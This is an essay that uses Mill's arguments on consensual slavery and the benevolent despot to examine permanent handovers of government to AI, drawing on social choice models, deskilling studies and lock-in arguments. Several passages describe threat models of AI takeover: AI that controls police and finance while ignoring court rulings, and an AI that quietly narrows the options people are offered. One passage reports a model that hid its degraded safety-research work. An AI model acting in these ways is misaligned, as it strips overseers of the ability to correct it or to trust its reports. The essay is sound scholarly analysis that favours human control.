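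People might not notice that they were losing control. In "relative disempowerment", they grow richer through investments or a state income while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. People would have little reason to resist while they were growing richer, and by the time they were struggling to meet basic needs, they might no longer be able to. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

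How well people are treated may depend less on their usefulness than some have argued. Pensioners do no paid work, yet most democracies look after them, partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, most of its adults still work, and pensioners have younger relatives who do. No society has existed in which hardly anyone's work mattered, so these examples can't settle how such a society would treat its people. It does seem clear that strikes, tax revolts and disobedient officials have force only while a ruler needs the people involved, so AI could make them useless without anyone banning them.

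### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux try to make such losses measurable with a model based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice between two options if, whenever all its members prefer one option, the group chooses it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

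Suppose a council of five humans decides by majority. Any three members are decisive, so the council has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. The council then replaces its members with AI systems, one at a time.

| Human members | AI members | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
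| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each step changes one seat, and the number of minimal coalitions stays at ten. But after the second replacement, the people on the council can dismiss the AI members only if all three agree, and after the third, they need an AI member's vote to do it.

The model's main result is that this kind of erosion has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The council's last row is that end state if the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, because no mixed trio can ever outvote them and the three decide every question by themselves. If the AI members often disagree, each person can still end up on the winning side by joining some of them.

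Having a single minimal coalition is not always a bad sign. If five people can act only unanimously, the only decisive coalition is all five together, and nobody has lost their say. An assessment therefore has to consider who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

Moon and Boudreaux call replacing the council's members "AI enfranchisement" because AI systems gain decision-making power. In "human disenfranchisement", people lose their role in making decisions. For example, if the council shrank from five people to three, any two could decide the outcome, so fewer people would hold all the power even though no AI system had a vote.

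In "agenda control", an AI system shapes the options that people can choose from. Suppose all five human members of a committee want to end a contract with an AI supplier, but the AI system that prepares their papers offers them only a five-year or a ten-year renewal. Any three members can still decide between those two, so a count of seats and coalitions would reveal no problem, but no coalition can choose to end the contract. To detect this, somebody would have to know which options the system had left out. Boudreaux told RAND that the effect would be practically invisible.

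The model treats AI systems as group members with their own preferences, so anyone applying it has to know who the members are. This is easy for a council with a written voting rule but harder for a ministry where an official signs whatever the AI recommends, because the analyst must judge whether the official is deciding anything. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. These signs are ambiguous too, since people may override a system less often because it has improved.

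The mathematics also does not explain why the end state would last. Boudreaux gives three reasons. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Only the first comes close to following from the model. The other two, which are about people and institutions, need separate evidence.

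*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much control people have from how securely they hold it. *H*, a number from 0 to 1, measures people's effective influence at a given time. *Q* is the probability, in the scenario under study, that they keep or regain that influence. Mill's argument is mainly about *Q*, which can be low even when *H* is high, as in a country whose ministers decide nearly everything except that an AI permanently commands the army. A country that lets AI make most of its decisions but keeps trained staff in reserve has a low *H* and perhaps a high *Q*.

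### Whether people keep the skill to take over

Mill expected people to lose abilities they did not use. In the *Principles of Political Economy* he described managing one's own affairs as an essential part of a people's practical education, and he thought people who expect the government to do everything for them have "their faculties only half developed". He had no measurements of this loss, but medical researchers now have some.

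In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this rate when doctors who regularly use AI work without it. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

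In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after installation, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

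Something other than the AI may explain part of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many procedures in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find.

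Another of the study's figures supports this caution. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also lower than the doctors' earlier rate without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors' skill may have declined, with the AI making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

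A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent when it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. Among the six experienced doctors, the share stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout.

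Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling could therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian evidence also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it.

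Other evidence from medicine is limited. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide any deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

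Experiments outside medicine give more reason for concern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more easily.

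Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse once the AI was gone, while those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A minister might make the same mistake by using the benefits office's current results to judge whether it could manage without AI.

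All these people had done the task without AI before, or could at least attempt it. A lasting loss is more likely among people who never learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which students and employers stop paying for training because they think AI will soon do the job. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related problem, in which good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and particular knowledge of one's own situation, and AI changes people's incentives to learn. If a caseworker no longer learns how claims work, her future colleagues can't learn it from her. A society could lose a skill as its experts retired, even if none of them forgot it.

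### Why nobody can stop alone

People who still have the skills and can see the danger may be unable to stop handing control to AI on their own. Mill describes this problem in section 12 of the same chapter, using factory hours as his example. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that if all factory workers cut their day from ten hours to nine, they would earn the same or nearly the same. But a worwho goes home after nine hours while everyone else stays for ten would lose his job or a tenth of his pay. An agreement among the workers would also be fragile, because the more of them keep it, the more any one of them gains by breaking it. They may all want the shorter day and still work the longer one, so they might need a law to limit their hours.

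Suppose ten banks let AI systems approve their loans, and each would feel safer if its staff reviewed the decisions. If all ten brought back human review, they would bear similar costs and none would lose customers to the others. If only one did, it would become slower and more expensive, and borrowers would go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind in this way. The pressure on armies could be much stronger, because a commander who waits for human approval might lose a battle to one who doesn't.

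Each bank keeps its legal right to stop using its AI system, and may keep the staff needed to do so, but stopping while the others continue would ruin it. This matters for Mill's evidence argument because a bank's continued use of the system is then poor evidence that it wants to use it. The same is true of a country that keeps delegating to AI because its rivals do.

In the factory example, Mill presents the law on hours as a way for the state to carry out workers' own judgment of their interests, which they cannot act on separately. A law requiring all ten banks to keep human reviewers would be similar if the banks wanted it. A society could therefore limit some kinds of delegation without claiming to know better than the people who delegate.

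The example fits less well when some competitors don't want a general stop. Mill's workers would all gain from the shorter day, but a company that expects to win a race has little to gain from everyone slowing down. Parliament could also bind all the workers, while countries automating their armies would have to rely on treaties, and each would worry that the others were cheating.

### Goals that do not age

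Authority given to an AI system would last for a very long time only if the system could survive rivals, opponents and its own errors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make this possible. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They treat whether such an institution is likely or desirable as separate questions.

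The first step of the argument is that digital systems can preserve information almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-thousand chance, *p*, of becoming corrupt in a given year, independently of the others. If a system keeps three copies and once a year corrects any that differs from the other two, it can lose the instruction only when at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that in any year is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in a hundred million. Human institutions, by contrast, have to pass their aims on to new people who may misunderstand or reject them.

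Something also has to act on the preserved goal. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI systems could carry it out competently, and that an institution could check newer systems against older ones for signs of drift. The institution would also have to prevent disruption from outside, so they suppose it starts with the support of most of the world's powers.

Finnveden and colleagues list what has made regimes unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Foreign armies ended the Nazi dictatorship, and a king's death helped end Danish absolutism. An AI ruler would not age, and a worldwide one would have no foreign enemies. If it also controlled schools and research, it could stop new values from spreading.

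Even a perfectly preserved goal needs interpretation. An AI might store the words "treat all persons equally" without error for ten thousand years and then have to decide whether they cover digital minds. The goal's effect would depend on that decision. Designers could also preserve the original system and consult it about each new case, but its answer would depend partly on how later systems described the case. The effects of an arrangement could therefore change even if its records were perfect, but this change would not give people back the power to correct it.

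Rival AI systems are another possible source of instability. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether values would stay fixed if several long-lived AI institutions had conflicting ones. Those values might change, because one institution could defeat another, or they could trade and compromise. But if one were defeated, the people living under it would get a new AI ruler, much as a slave gets a new master when the old one loses a lawsuit. Rivals might also agree to leave one another alone, which would make each more secure than before.

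*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, replies that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. That may be right, but Mill's objection does not require the handover to last for ever. A handover of only two hundred years, far less than Finnveden and his co-authors describe, would span the whole lives of several generations.

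### A handover that needs no court

Refusing to enforce a slavery contract protects someone who sold himself, because his master needs other people's help to hold him. The same refusal would not protect people who gave control to an AI system that already runs the police, because the system does not need anyone's help to keep its position.

Suppose a country's highest court rules that parliament had no power to hand over the government, so the handover is void. For the ruling to have any effect, somebody has to take back the bank accounts, the communications networks and the command of the police. If AI systems control all of these and do not accept the ruling, the judges have nobody to enforce it. Their decision may be correct in law, but it has no more effect than telling the labourer who is thousands of miles from home that he may leave.

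A handover could last even if the AI systems were willing to obey. If they accepted the ruling and offered to shut down that evening, the judges would probably ask them to carry on if nobody else could run the power grid, pay pensions or schedule operations. The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in 1985, when it found that almost all of Manitoba's laws were invalid because the legislature had passed them only in English. It kept the laws temporarily in force, since the province would otherwise have had hardly any law. Manitoba could end the emergency by translating its statutes and passing them again, but a country without trained officials would have no such remedy.

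A court can refuse to enforce a slavery contract in its third year or its thirtieth, and the slave can then walk away. With a handover to AI, the protection has to come earlier, while people can still decline or reverse the transfer. Mill's remedy can help during that time. For example, courts could refuse to enforce a clause in which a ministry promised never to stop using a supplier's AI system. But once people lost the practical ability to reverse the transfer, voiding the agreement would not restore that ability.

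Mill's harm principle can justify preventing a handover of control to AI, because a handover also binds people who have not agreed to it. His slavery passage does not justify prevention, which is a stronger measure than refusing to enforce a handover. Mill's call for a criminal penalty in the coolie letter is a partial precedent for prevention.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warns that governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent wrongs than the power to punish them. Officials who could stop any delegation that might become permanent could interfere with many useful systems, most of which would probably have stayed reversible. The danger is greater because, as Boudreaux says, there may be no clear moment at which people lose control. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting on every suspicion would deny people the benefits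 of AI for little gain.

### The evidence from 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could still take leading AI systems out of use. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July.

This is good evidence that such models have not yet escaped human control, and counts against any claim that delegation has already become a handover. It is weaker evidence about the future. Customers could still use older models or those of Anthropic's competitors, so the withdrawal did not test whether they could manage without AI. The order also went to a company run by people, who are subject to the courts. Officials could issue the order and Anthropic could comply without the models' cooperation. Withdrawing an AI that paid the country's pensions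 and commanded its police would test far more of the conditions for taking authority back.

OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This matters because people who want to take authority back from one AI system may need another to inspect it, train their staff or build a replacement. OpenAI did discover the problem, so people can catch at least some failures of this kind. But if they missed one, they could believe for years that they were able to take authority back, and learn otherwise only when they tried.

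## Whether a wise and benevolent AI ruler would answer the objection

Suppose a country permanently hands its government to an AI system, and the system governs well. The courts are quick and fair, the hospitals have no waiting lists, and there have been no wars. Forty years later, hardly anybody wants human government back. When people are this well off, it may seem pedantic to complain that they cannot undo the handover.

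In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill answered a very similar proposal. People in his day often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill called this a "most pernicious misconception", and parts of his reply apply better to an AI ruler than to any king.

### Mill's good despot

Mill first grants nearly everything a defender of the good despot could ask for, including good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able people in every post. He then points out that the despot would need detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district, yet would have only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself might manage this. But Mill says his argument does not depend on this difficulty. Even if a ruler could overcome it, there would still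 be one ruler of "superhuman mental activity" and a people with nothing to decide.

Under the despot, a woman who would once have studied drainage because her town was about to vote on a new sewer can only send in a suggestion. Mill thinks very few people bother to think when it will have no effect, so she stops studying. After some years she knows about public works only as people who have never held a tool know about carpentry. Mill also believes that feelings need action to sustain them, and that a person with nothing to do for his country will not care about it, so she then loses her concern as well. She still runs her household and her business, and a few scholars and officials still study government, but most people turn to money and private amusement.

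Mill describes a good despotism as one in which people's minds are "formed by, and consenting to," the surrender of their own energies. Forty years of contentment under such a despot would be partly a result of the arrangement, so the despot's popularity would not be independent evidence in its favour.

The despot could try to prevent this by allowing a free press, local self-government and an elected council. Mill agrees that these would remove much of the harm. But public opinion would sometimes turn against his policies. If he gave way each time, he would have become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict, which Mill thought he would lose. Mill adds that the people could never forget that they held their freedoms "on sufferance". Because the despot could take these freedoms back at any moment, they would legally be slaves,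 though of an indulgent master.

Mill expected the people to win against a despot because human despots depend on human soldiers and officials. For the same reason, he thought a despot who really educated his subjects would eventually face a demand for self-government. An AI ruler with its own police could educate people very well and still refuse that demand forever.

Other parts of Mill's reply are weaker against AI. He predicted that a nation under a good despot would decline within a few generations and might be conquered, but an AI government could defend a passive people. He also thought a good despot did more lasting damage than a bad one, and gave the example of Augustus, whose mild rule he believed had left the Romans without the spirit to resist his cruel successor, Tiberius. An AI ruler would not die and leave its power to an heir, although a faulty update could similarly turn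 a good ruler into a bad one.

Mill's psychological prediction is also open to doubt. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still study the game. But a chess player's own moves still decide her games. A closer comparison would be a student debate on the national budget, which has no effect on the budget itself. Such debates are instructive and enjoyable, but few adults would keep them up for life. Medical studies of skill loss give Mill's prediction only mixed support, so it is plausible but unproven.

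In the *Principles*, Mill gives two reasons for leaving people to manage many of their own affairs, and only the second would still apply under a very capable AI ruler. The first is that even a government cleverer than any single citizen must be inferior to all the citizens together, because it can employ only some of the country's talent. An AI might know more than everyone combined, in which case this argument would fail. The second is that people learn to judge by managing their common affairs. This would matter even more under an AI, because very able rulers have intellectual superiority "as an additional weapon" alongside their legal power. If an AI ruler proposed to halve pensions and said that the economy required it, people without such practice could not judge the claim for themselves.

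### A friendly master

An AI that somehow kept everyone alert and public-spirited would escape much of Mill's criticism, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection would still apply. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if computers took control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have responded by trying to make powerful AI friendly. Sparrow argues that even complete success would leave people enslaved, because they would still be pets, however kind their owner.

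His argument relies on the idea of domination, which means being subject to someone who can interfere with you at will, even if they never do. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the modern theory from Roman ideas about masters and slaves. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. Although the worker has latitude, she lacks liberty because she speaks only with her employer's permission.

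Even if a friendly AI interfered only for people's good, Sparrow argues, its power would be compatible with freedom only if the people under it could contest its decisions and make their objections count. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. It might consult everyone and do exactly as they asked, but it could stop whenever it chose.

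Designers might build an AI that would never want to override people. Sparrow admits that this case strains our ideas of freedom and possibility. He still thinks such an AI would dominate people, because it could act against them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to want to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, since its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

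The difference between an AI that never wants to harm people and one that cannot want to seems too small to decide whether those people are free. Pettit's account suggests a better reason for Sparrow's conclusion. Pettit thinks people can be free without complete legal protection against the powerful. For example, social pressure may be enough to stop a rich man from bullying his poorer neighbours if he would lose everyone's respect. The neighbours can rely on that pressure even if his character changes, whereas an AI's good character would no longer protect people if that character changed.

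Not everyone accepts that unused power makes people unfree. On the rival, negative conception, freedom is the absence of interference. The philosopher Ian Carter, whom *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes, argues that this conception can explain most of what is wrong with domination, because dominated people are more likely to suffer interference. This was surely true of slaves. But a reliably benevolent AI might make interference only slightly more likely, and then people would lose very little freedom in Carter's sense.

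Niko Kolodny, another critic of Pettit's view, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit reports, Kolodny holds that this relation can exist only between individual, natural persons who are in some way conscious of the difference in power. Kolodny is not discussing AI in Pettit's account, but his view seems to imply that an AI government would not make anyone inferior in this sense. It might even end much of the subordination among human beings. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, but he finds this less clear. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without knowing it, so on his view the contented citizens of the AI state would still be unfree.

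### Consenting to a kind master

The first citizens of the AI state chose their ruler, and their grandchildren still approve of it. Lovett (2009), in *Mill on consensual domination*, argues that Mill's slavery passage cannot explain why such consent is not enough. Lovett thinks *On Liberty* uses the negative conception of freedom, as the absence of interference, and that Mill's argument fails on that conception. A kind master may rarely interfere with his slave, while a free man can take on children, a large house and a demanding job until he has less freedom from interference than the slave. Some of these steps are irreversible, yet Mill would not let the state forbid any of them. If slavery were wrong only because it took away too much freedom of this kind, the state would have to supervise the free man's choices too.

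According to Lovett, slavery is wrong because it is domination, and Mill implicitly accepted this in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). In *On Liberty* he had been willing to tolerate even polygamy if the wives had consented and could leave, but ten years later he no longer thought easier divorce would be enough. Defenders of the marriage laws said women accepted them voluntarily. Mill replied that families brought girls up to live for others, that a wife depended on her husband's will for every pleasure, and that women could achieve most of their ambitions only by marrying. In those conditions it was reasonable for a woman to marry, but her consent did not justify her husband's power. Mill wanted to open other occupations to women so that they would not need to marry on bad terms. He did not want to ban marriage, which would have taken away the best choice many women had.

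A girl born under the AI government would be in much the same position as the Victorian bride. AI teachers would raise her, and she could do little without the government's help. Her approval of it might be sincere, and even sensible given her alternatives, but it would still be poor evidence that the AI ought to have such power over her.

Lovett is right that counting how often a master interferes cannot explain what is wrong with having a kind one. But Mill had the better explanation by 1861, when he wrote that people with much practical liberty are still slaves if their ruler can withdraw it whenever he likes. The same idea fits the slavery passage if we read it as about who can end the arrangement. The overworked father can sell the house and leave the job without anyone's permission, but a slave cannot leave even the kindest master.

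### Powerful AI without a ruler

People could perhaps have very powerful AI without being ruled by it. Bales (2024) distinguishes power over people from the power to do things in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. A researcher who cures a cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and her patients can do more too. Even power over people need not disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but he does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.

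Bales then assumes, pessimistically, that AI systems will seek power, get it and care nothing for human flourishing. He argues that even these systems would not necessarily take control of people. They would have a motive to do so only if they could overpower people but still needed human labour or feared human resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade, and between nations it often does not. The most radical outcomes would depend on the systems' goals. A system that wants to make as much money as possible for ever might take everything people need, but one that wants only to give good advice on a share sale in the next minute would not.

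So an AI's abilities alone do not show that it will rule over people. But Bales does not try to answer Sparrow's objection. He thinks AI systems this powerful would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never used that power, and he sets that possibility aside to study active control. The comparison with the coach also depends on the players being able to leave the team. Bales's argument is more useful to someone who wants highly capable AI under human government than to someone who wants government by AI.

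In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep the Earth and flourish there while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Humans have lost their say over most of civilisation but still govern themselves, so they have not sold themselves in Mill's sense. Bales suggests that the AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they cared about people a little, or because people had weapons that deterred an attack. If people's only protection were the AI systems' concern for them, they would govern themselves only as long as the AI systems allowed it. Weapons would give them some security of their own, though it would be frightening to depend on them.

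Some people would welcome a world in which AI systems held most of the power, as long as the change was gradual and peaceful. They compare humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the industrial revolution although many of its members grew richer. They also argue that AI systems with sophisticated minds would deserve freedom for their own sake. Almost everyone would be horrified if parents genetically engineered a child to serve them and rewrote its mind whenever it wanted something for itself. On this view, it shouldn't matter that an AI's mind is not biological. A further, practical argument is that AI systems would have less reason to rebel if they could own property and pursue their own goals within the law. People could extend these freedoms gradually as they learned how the systems behaved.

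It would be strange to use Mill's argument against slavery to justify enslaving AI systems that really had minds of their own, but their right to freedom would not give them a right to rule. A child who grows up gets one vote and control of her own life, not permanent authority over her parents. The comparison is even harder to apply to AI systems because they can be copied, and if every copy had a vote, a company could produce a majority overnight. Sharing power with AI systems would also become a handover, however peaceful, if people's influence shrank until they could no longer change the rules. Bales argues that if AI systems with moral status already existed in great numbers, it might be just for them to have the greater influence, but that it does not follow that people should want to create that situation.

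### Whether good lives matter more

A critic who puts welfare first may accept all this and still think it matters little who decides. Suppose the mistakes of human governments cause twenty thousand deaths a year in one country, through bad hospitals, delayed medicines and dangerous roads, and an AI ruler would prevent these deaths. Losing one's life is far worse than losing a vote, and most voters lose little when they lose their vote, because they never change the result of an election. The critic thinks we should judge governments by their results, as patients judge surgeons.

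The political philosopher David Estlund, who believes in democracy, asks in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) whether people must share power equally even if rule by the wise, or "epistocracy", would produce much better and more just decisions. He observes that citizens of a democracy are still subject to other people's wills, because each must obey what the rest decide. But democracy gives them symmetry, meaning that nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks. An AI ruler would end this symmetry. Estlund thinks the case for epistocracy needs an answer, and that one cannot simply declare that symmetry outweighs any improvement, however large.

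Someone might answer by ranking liberty above all other goods, as the philosopher John Rawls did with certain basic liberties. In a chapter on Rawls's criticism of Mill, Robert Amdur objects that such a rule forbids sacrificing even a little liberty for enormous gains to the worst off. He thinks Rawls showed why these liberties matter but not why they must always come first. Mill could not have used Rawls's answer, since he based his case on utility and accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency. Sparrow also concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

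Mill could reply that the critic counts only lives and comforts, when using one's judgment is also part of a good life. This is true, but few people would let a child die so that voters could keep practising their judgment. A better reply is that the AI could save the same twenty thousand people under delegation, with voters still able to dismiss it, so the critic has to show that they would foolishly do so.

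The critic also has to explain how anyone would know that the AI was still wise. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people can rely on human judgment only while the means of correcting it are "kept constantly at hand". A doctor deserves trust partly because colleagues can examine her results and tell her she is wrong. An AI might earn the same trust during a trial period in which people could check its work and remove it. After a handover it could control the statistics, the auditors and the schools that trained the auditors, so its record of success would be much weaker evidence. If the critic assumes that the AI will be good forever, a utilitarian has little reason to refuse very large gains, but a society deciding whether to hand over control could not know that the assumption was true.

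### Children and "barbarians"

Mill exempted children and peoples he called "barbarians" from his principle of liberty, which suggests another argument for AI rule. He thought a "barbarian" people would be fortunate to find a despot like Charlemagne or the Mughal emperor Akbar. If AI came to surpass adults as far as adults surpass small children, it might seem entitled to govern adults for the same reason.

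But Mill says that liberty applies once people have become capable of improving through "free and equal discussion", regardless of how they compare with their ruler. A professor of medicine may not take charge of her neighbour's diet, even though she knows far more about nutrition, because he, unlike a two-year-old, can listen to her reasons and change his mind. He would still be able to do so if somebody built an AI that knew more than the professor. Estlund similarly thinks that a gap in competence can sometimes justify paternalistic interference, but probably not with someone who is already quite competent, however much better the other person's judgment is.

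The threshold might move, however. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that a majority with technologically enhanced minds could be justified in restricting other people's liberties for their own good, as societies now restrict people they consider mentally incompetent. An adult who can manage her money today might be helpless in an economy where AI systems wrote contracts with a million clauses. This is a real difficulty, but someone who can't manage a task may still be able to learn from discussion. Most people can't evaluate a new drug, but they can compare what experts tell them and decide which risks they will accept. If AI systems had made the world too complicated for people, it would also be perverse to treat that as giving the systems a right to rule. Mill's account of the good despot suggests that AI rule could push people below the threshold by leaving them nothing important to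 discuss.

The threshold reply is harder to defend in politics than in private life, because a foolish voter harms other people as well as himself. Estlund notes that this makes it more plausible to let competence count. Mill let it count by proposing extra votes for educated people, but not so many that they could outvote the rest of the community. Similarly, a society might give an AI's advice great weight, or even give the AI some votes, without letting it overrule everyone.

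Even if people did stand to AI as children stand to adults, Mill's exceptions would not justify a handover. Parents have authority over a child until she grows up, and Mill allowed despotism over a people only as a means of improving them. A permanent ruler would keep its authority however much its subjects matured.

Mill himself badly misapplied the threshold. From 1823 to 1858 he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and his chapter on the good despot treats "an Oriental people" as a standard example of stagnation. In 1823 the Company's government in Bengal began requiring newspapers to have licences. The Indian reformer Rammohun Roy and others petitioned against the rule, arguing among other things that a free press helped rulers discover their mistakes. Indians were therefore giving good reasons for free discussion decades before Mill published a theory that counted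 peoples like them as not yet ready for it. Akbar himself had held debates among scholars of different religions in the 1570s.

Mill's exception had other faults besides prejudice. The law treats childhood as a stage that each person leaves at a known age, but Mill applied his exception to whole peoples, including their judges and scholars, and set no date or test for its end. In practice the rulers decided when their subjects were ready to govern themselves, and the rulers lost power if they decided that their subjects were ready. It is also unclear how despotism could teach self-government if Mill was right that people lose their judgment when they have nothing to decide. He made that criticism of despotism over countries "at all advanced in civilisation", but having nothing to decide should have the same effect on people elsewhere.

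An AI that promised to govern only until humanity was mature would be in the Company's position. It would choose the standard of maturity and judge whether people had met it, and its own rule might prevent them from meeting it.

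## What the power to withdraw is worth and how to keep it

People who want to be able to dismiss an AI government must keep paying to train judges, tax inspectors and caseworkers for work that the AI does better, and to hold reviews and votes that may never change anything. If the AI governs well for forty years, most of this spending will look like waste. Whether it was worthwhile depends on what might have gone wrong and whether people could have stopped it.

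### The value of finding out first

Economists studied a similar question about wild land. Suppose a government could open a mine in an untouched forest. It cannot undo the mine, but if it waits, it can still dig next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving the land has extra value in such cases, which a government overlooks if it ignores the chance to learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

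This extra value is usually called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the commitment is irreversible and people are uncertain but can expect to learn more. People often use "option value" more loosely to mean the value of being able to change course.

Later economists found that the result often fails when the question is how much to commit, not just whether to. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. People could learn something about AI government by waiting for research or another country's experience. But they might discover how an AI treats an unpopular minority in its sixth year only by letting it govern for six years. Option value is therefore a reason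 to choose a trial that people can end over a permanent handover, and sometimes over doing nothing.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that standard expected-value reasoning, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, will systematically undervalue the ability to act differently later. This is true if the sum treats the decision as final, but it can include this option value if it counts what people would do once they had learned more.

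### A worked example

Suppose a country is considering ten years of AI rule. With probability 0.8 the AI will govern well, and each year will be 10 units better than a year under human government. With probability 0.2 it will govern badly, and each year will be 30 units worse. People cannot tell beforehand which they will get, but they will know after a year. The numbers are invented, and the ten-year limit only keeps the calculation short.

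If the handover is permanent, people cannot act on what they learn, and its expected value is:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Now suppose they can try to end bad rule after the first year, and succeed with probability *r*. If they succeed, they lose 30 in that year and then go back to human government, which counts as zero. If they fail, they lose 300. Success therefore saves 270, but they need it only if the AI governs badly, so the expected value becomes:

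20 + 0.2 × 270 × *r* = 20 + 54*r*

The power to withdraw is worth 54*r*. If keeping it means losing 3 units in each of the ten years, the total loss is 30, so the power is worth keeping only when *r* is greater than about 0.56.

The chance *r* depends on the five conditions for withdrawing authority, which range from having a legal right to having enough agreement to act. If the conditions are independent and equally likely to hold, each must have a chance of about 0.89 for *r* to reach 0.56. If each has a chance of 0.8, *r* is only 0.33, and the power to withdraw is worth about 18 units, which is less than it costs. A country can therefore spend more on safeguards than they are worth because they would probably fail.

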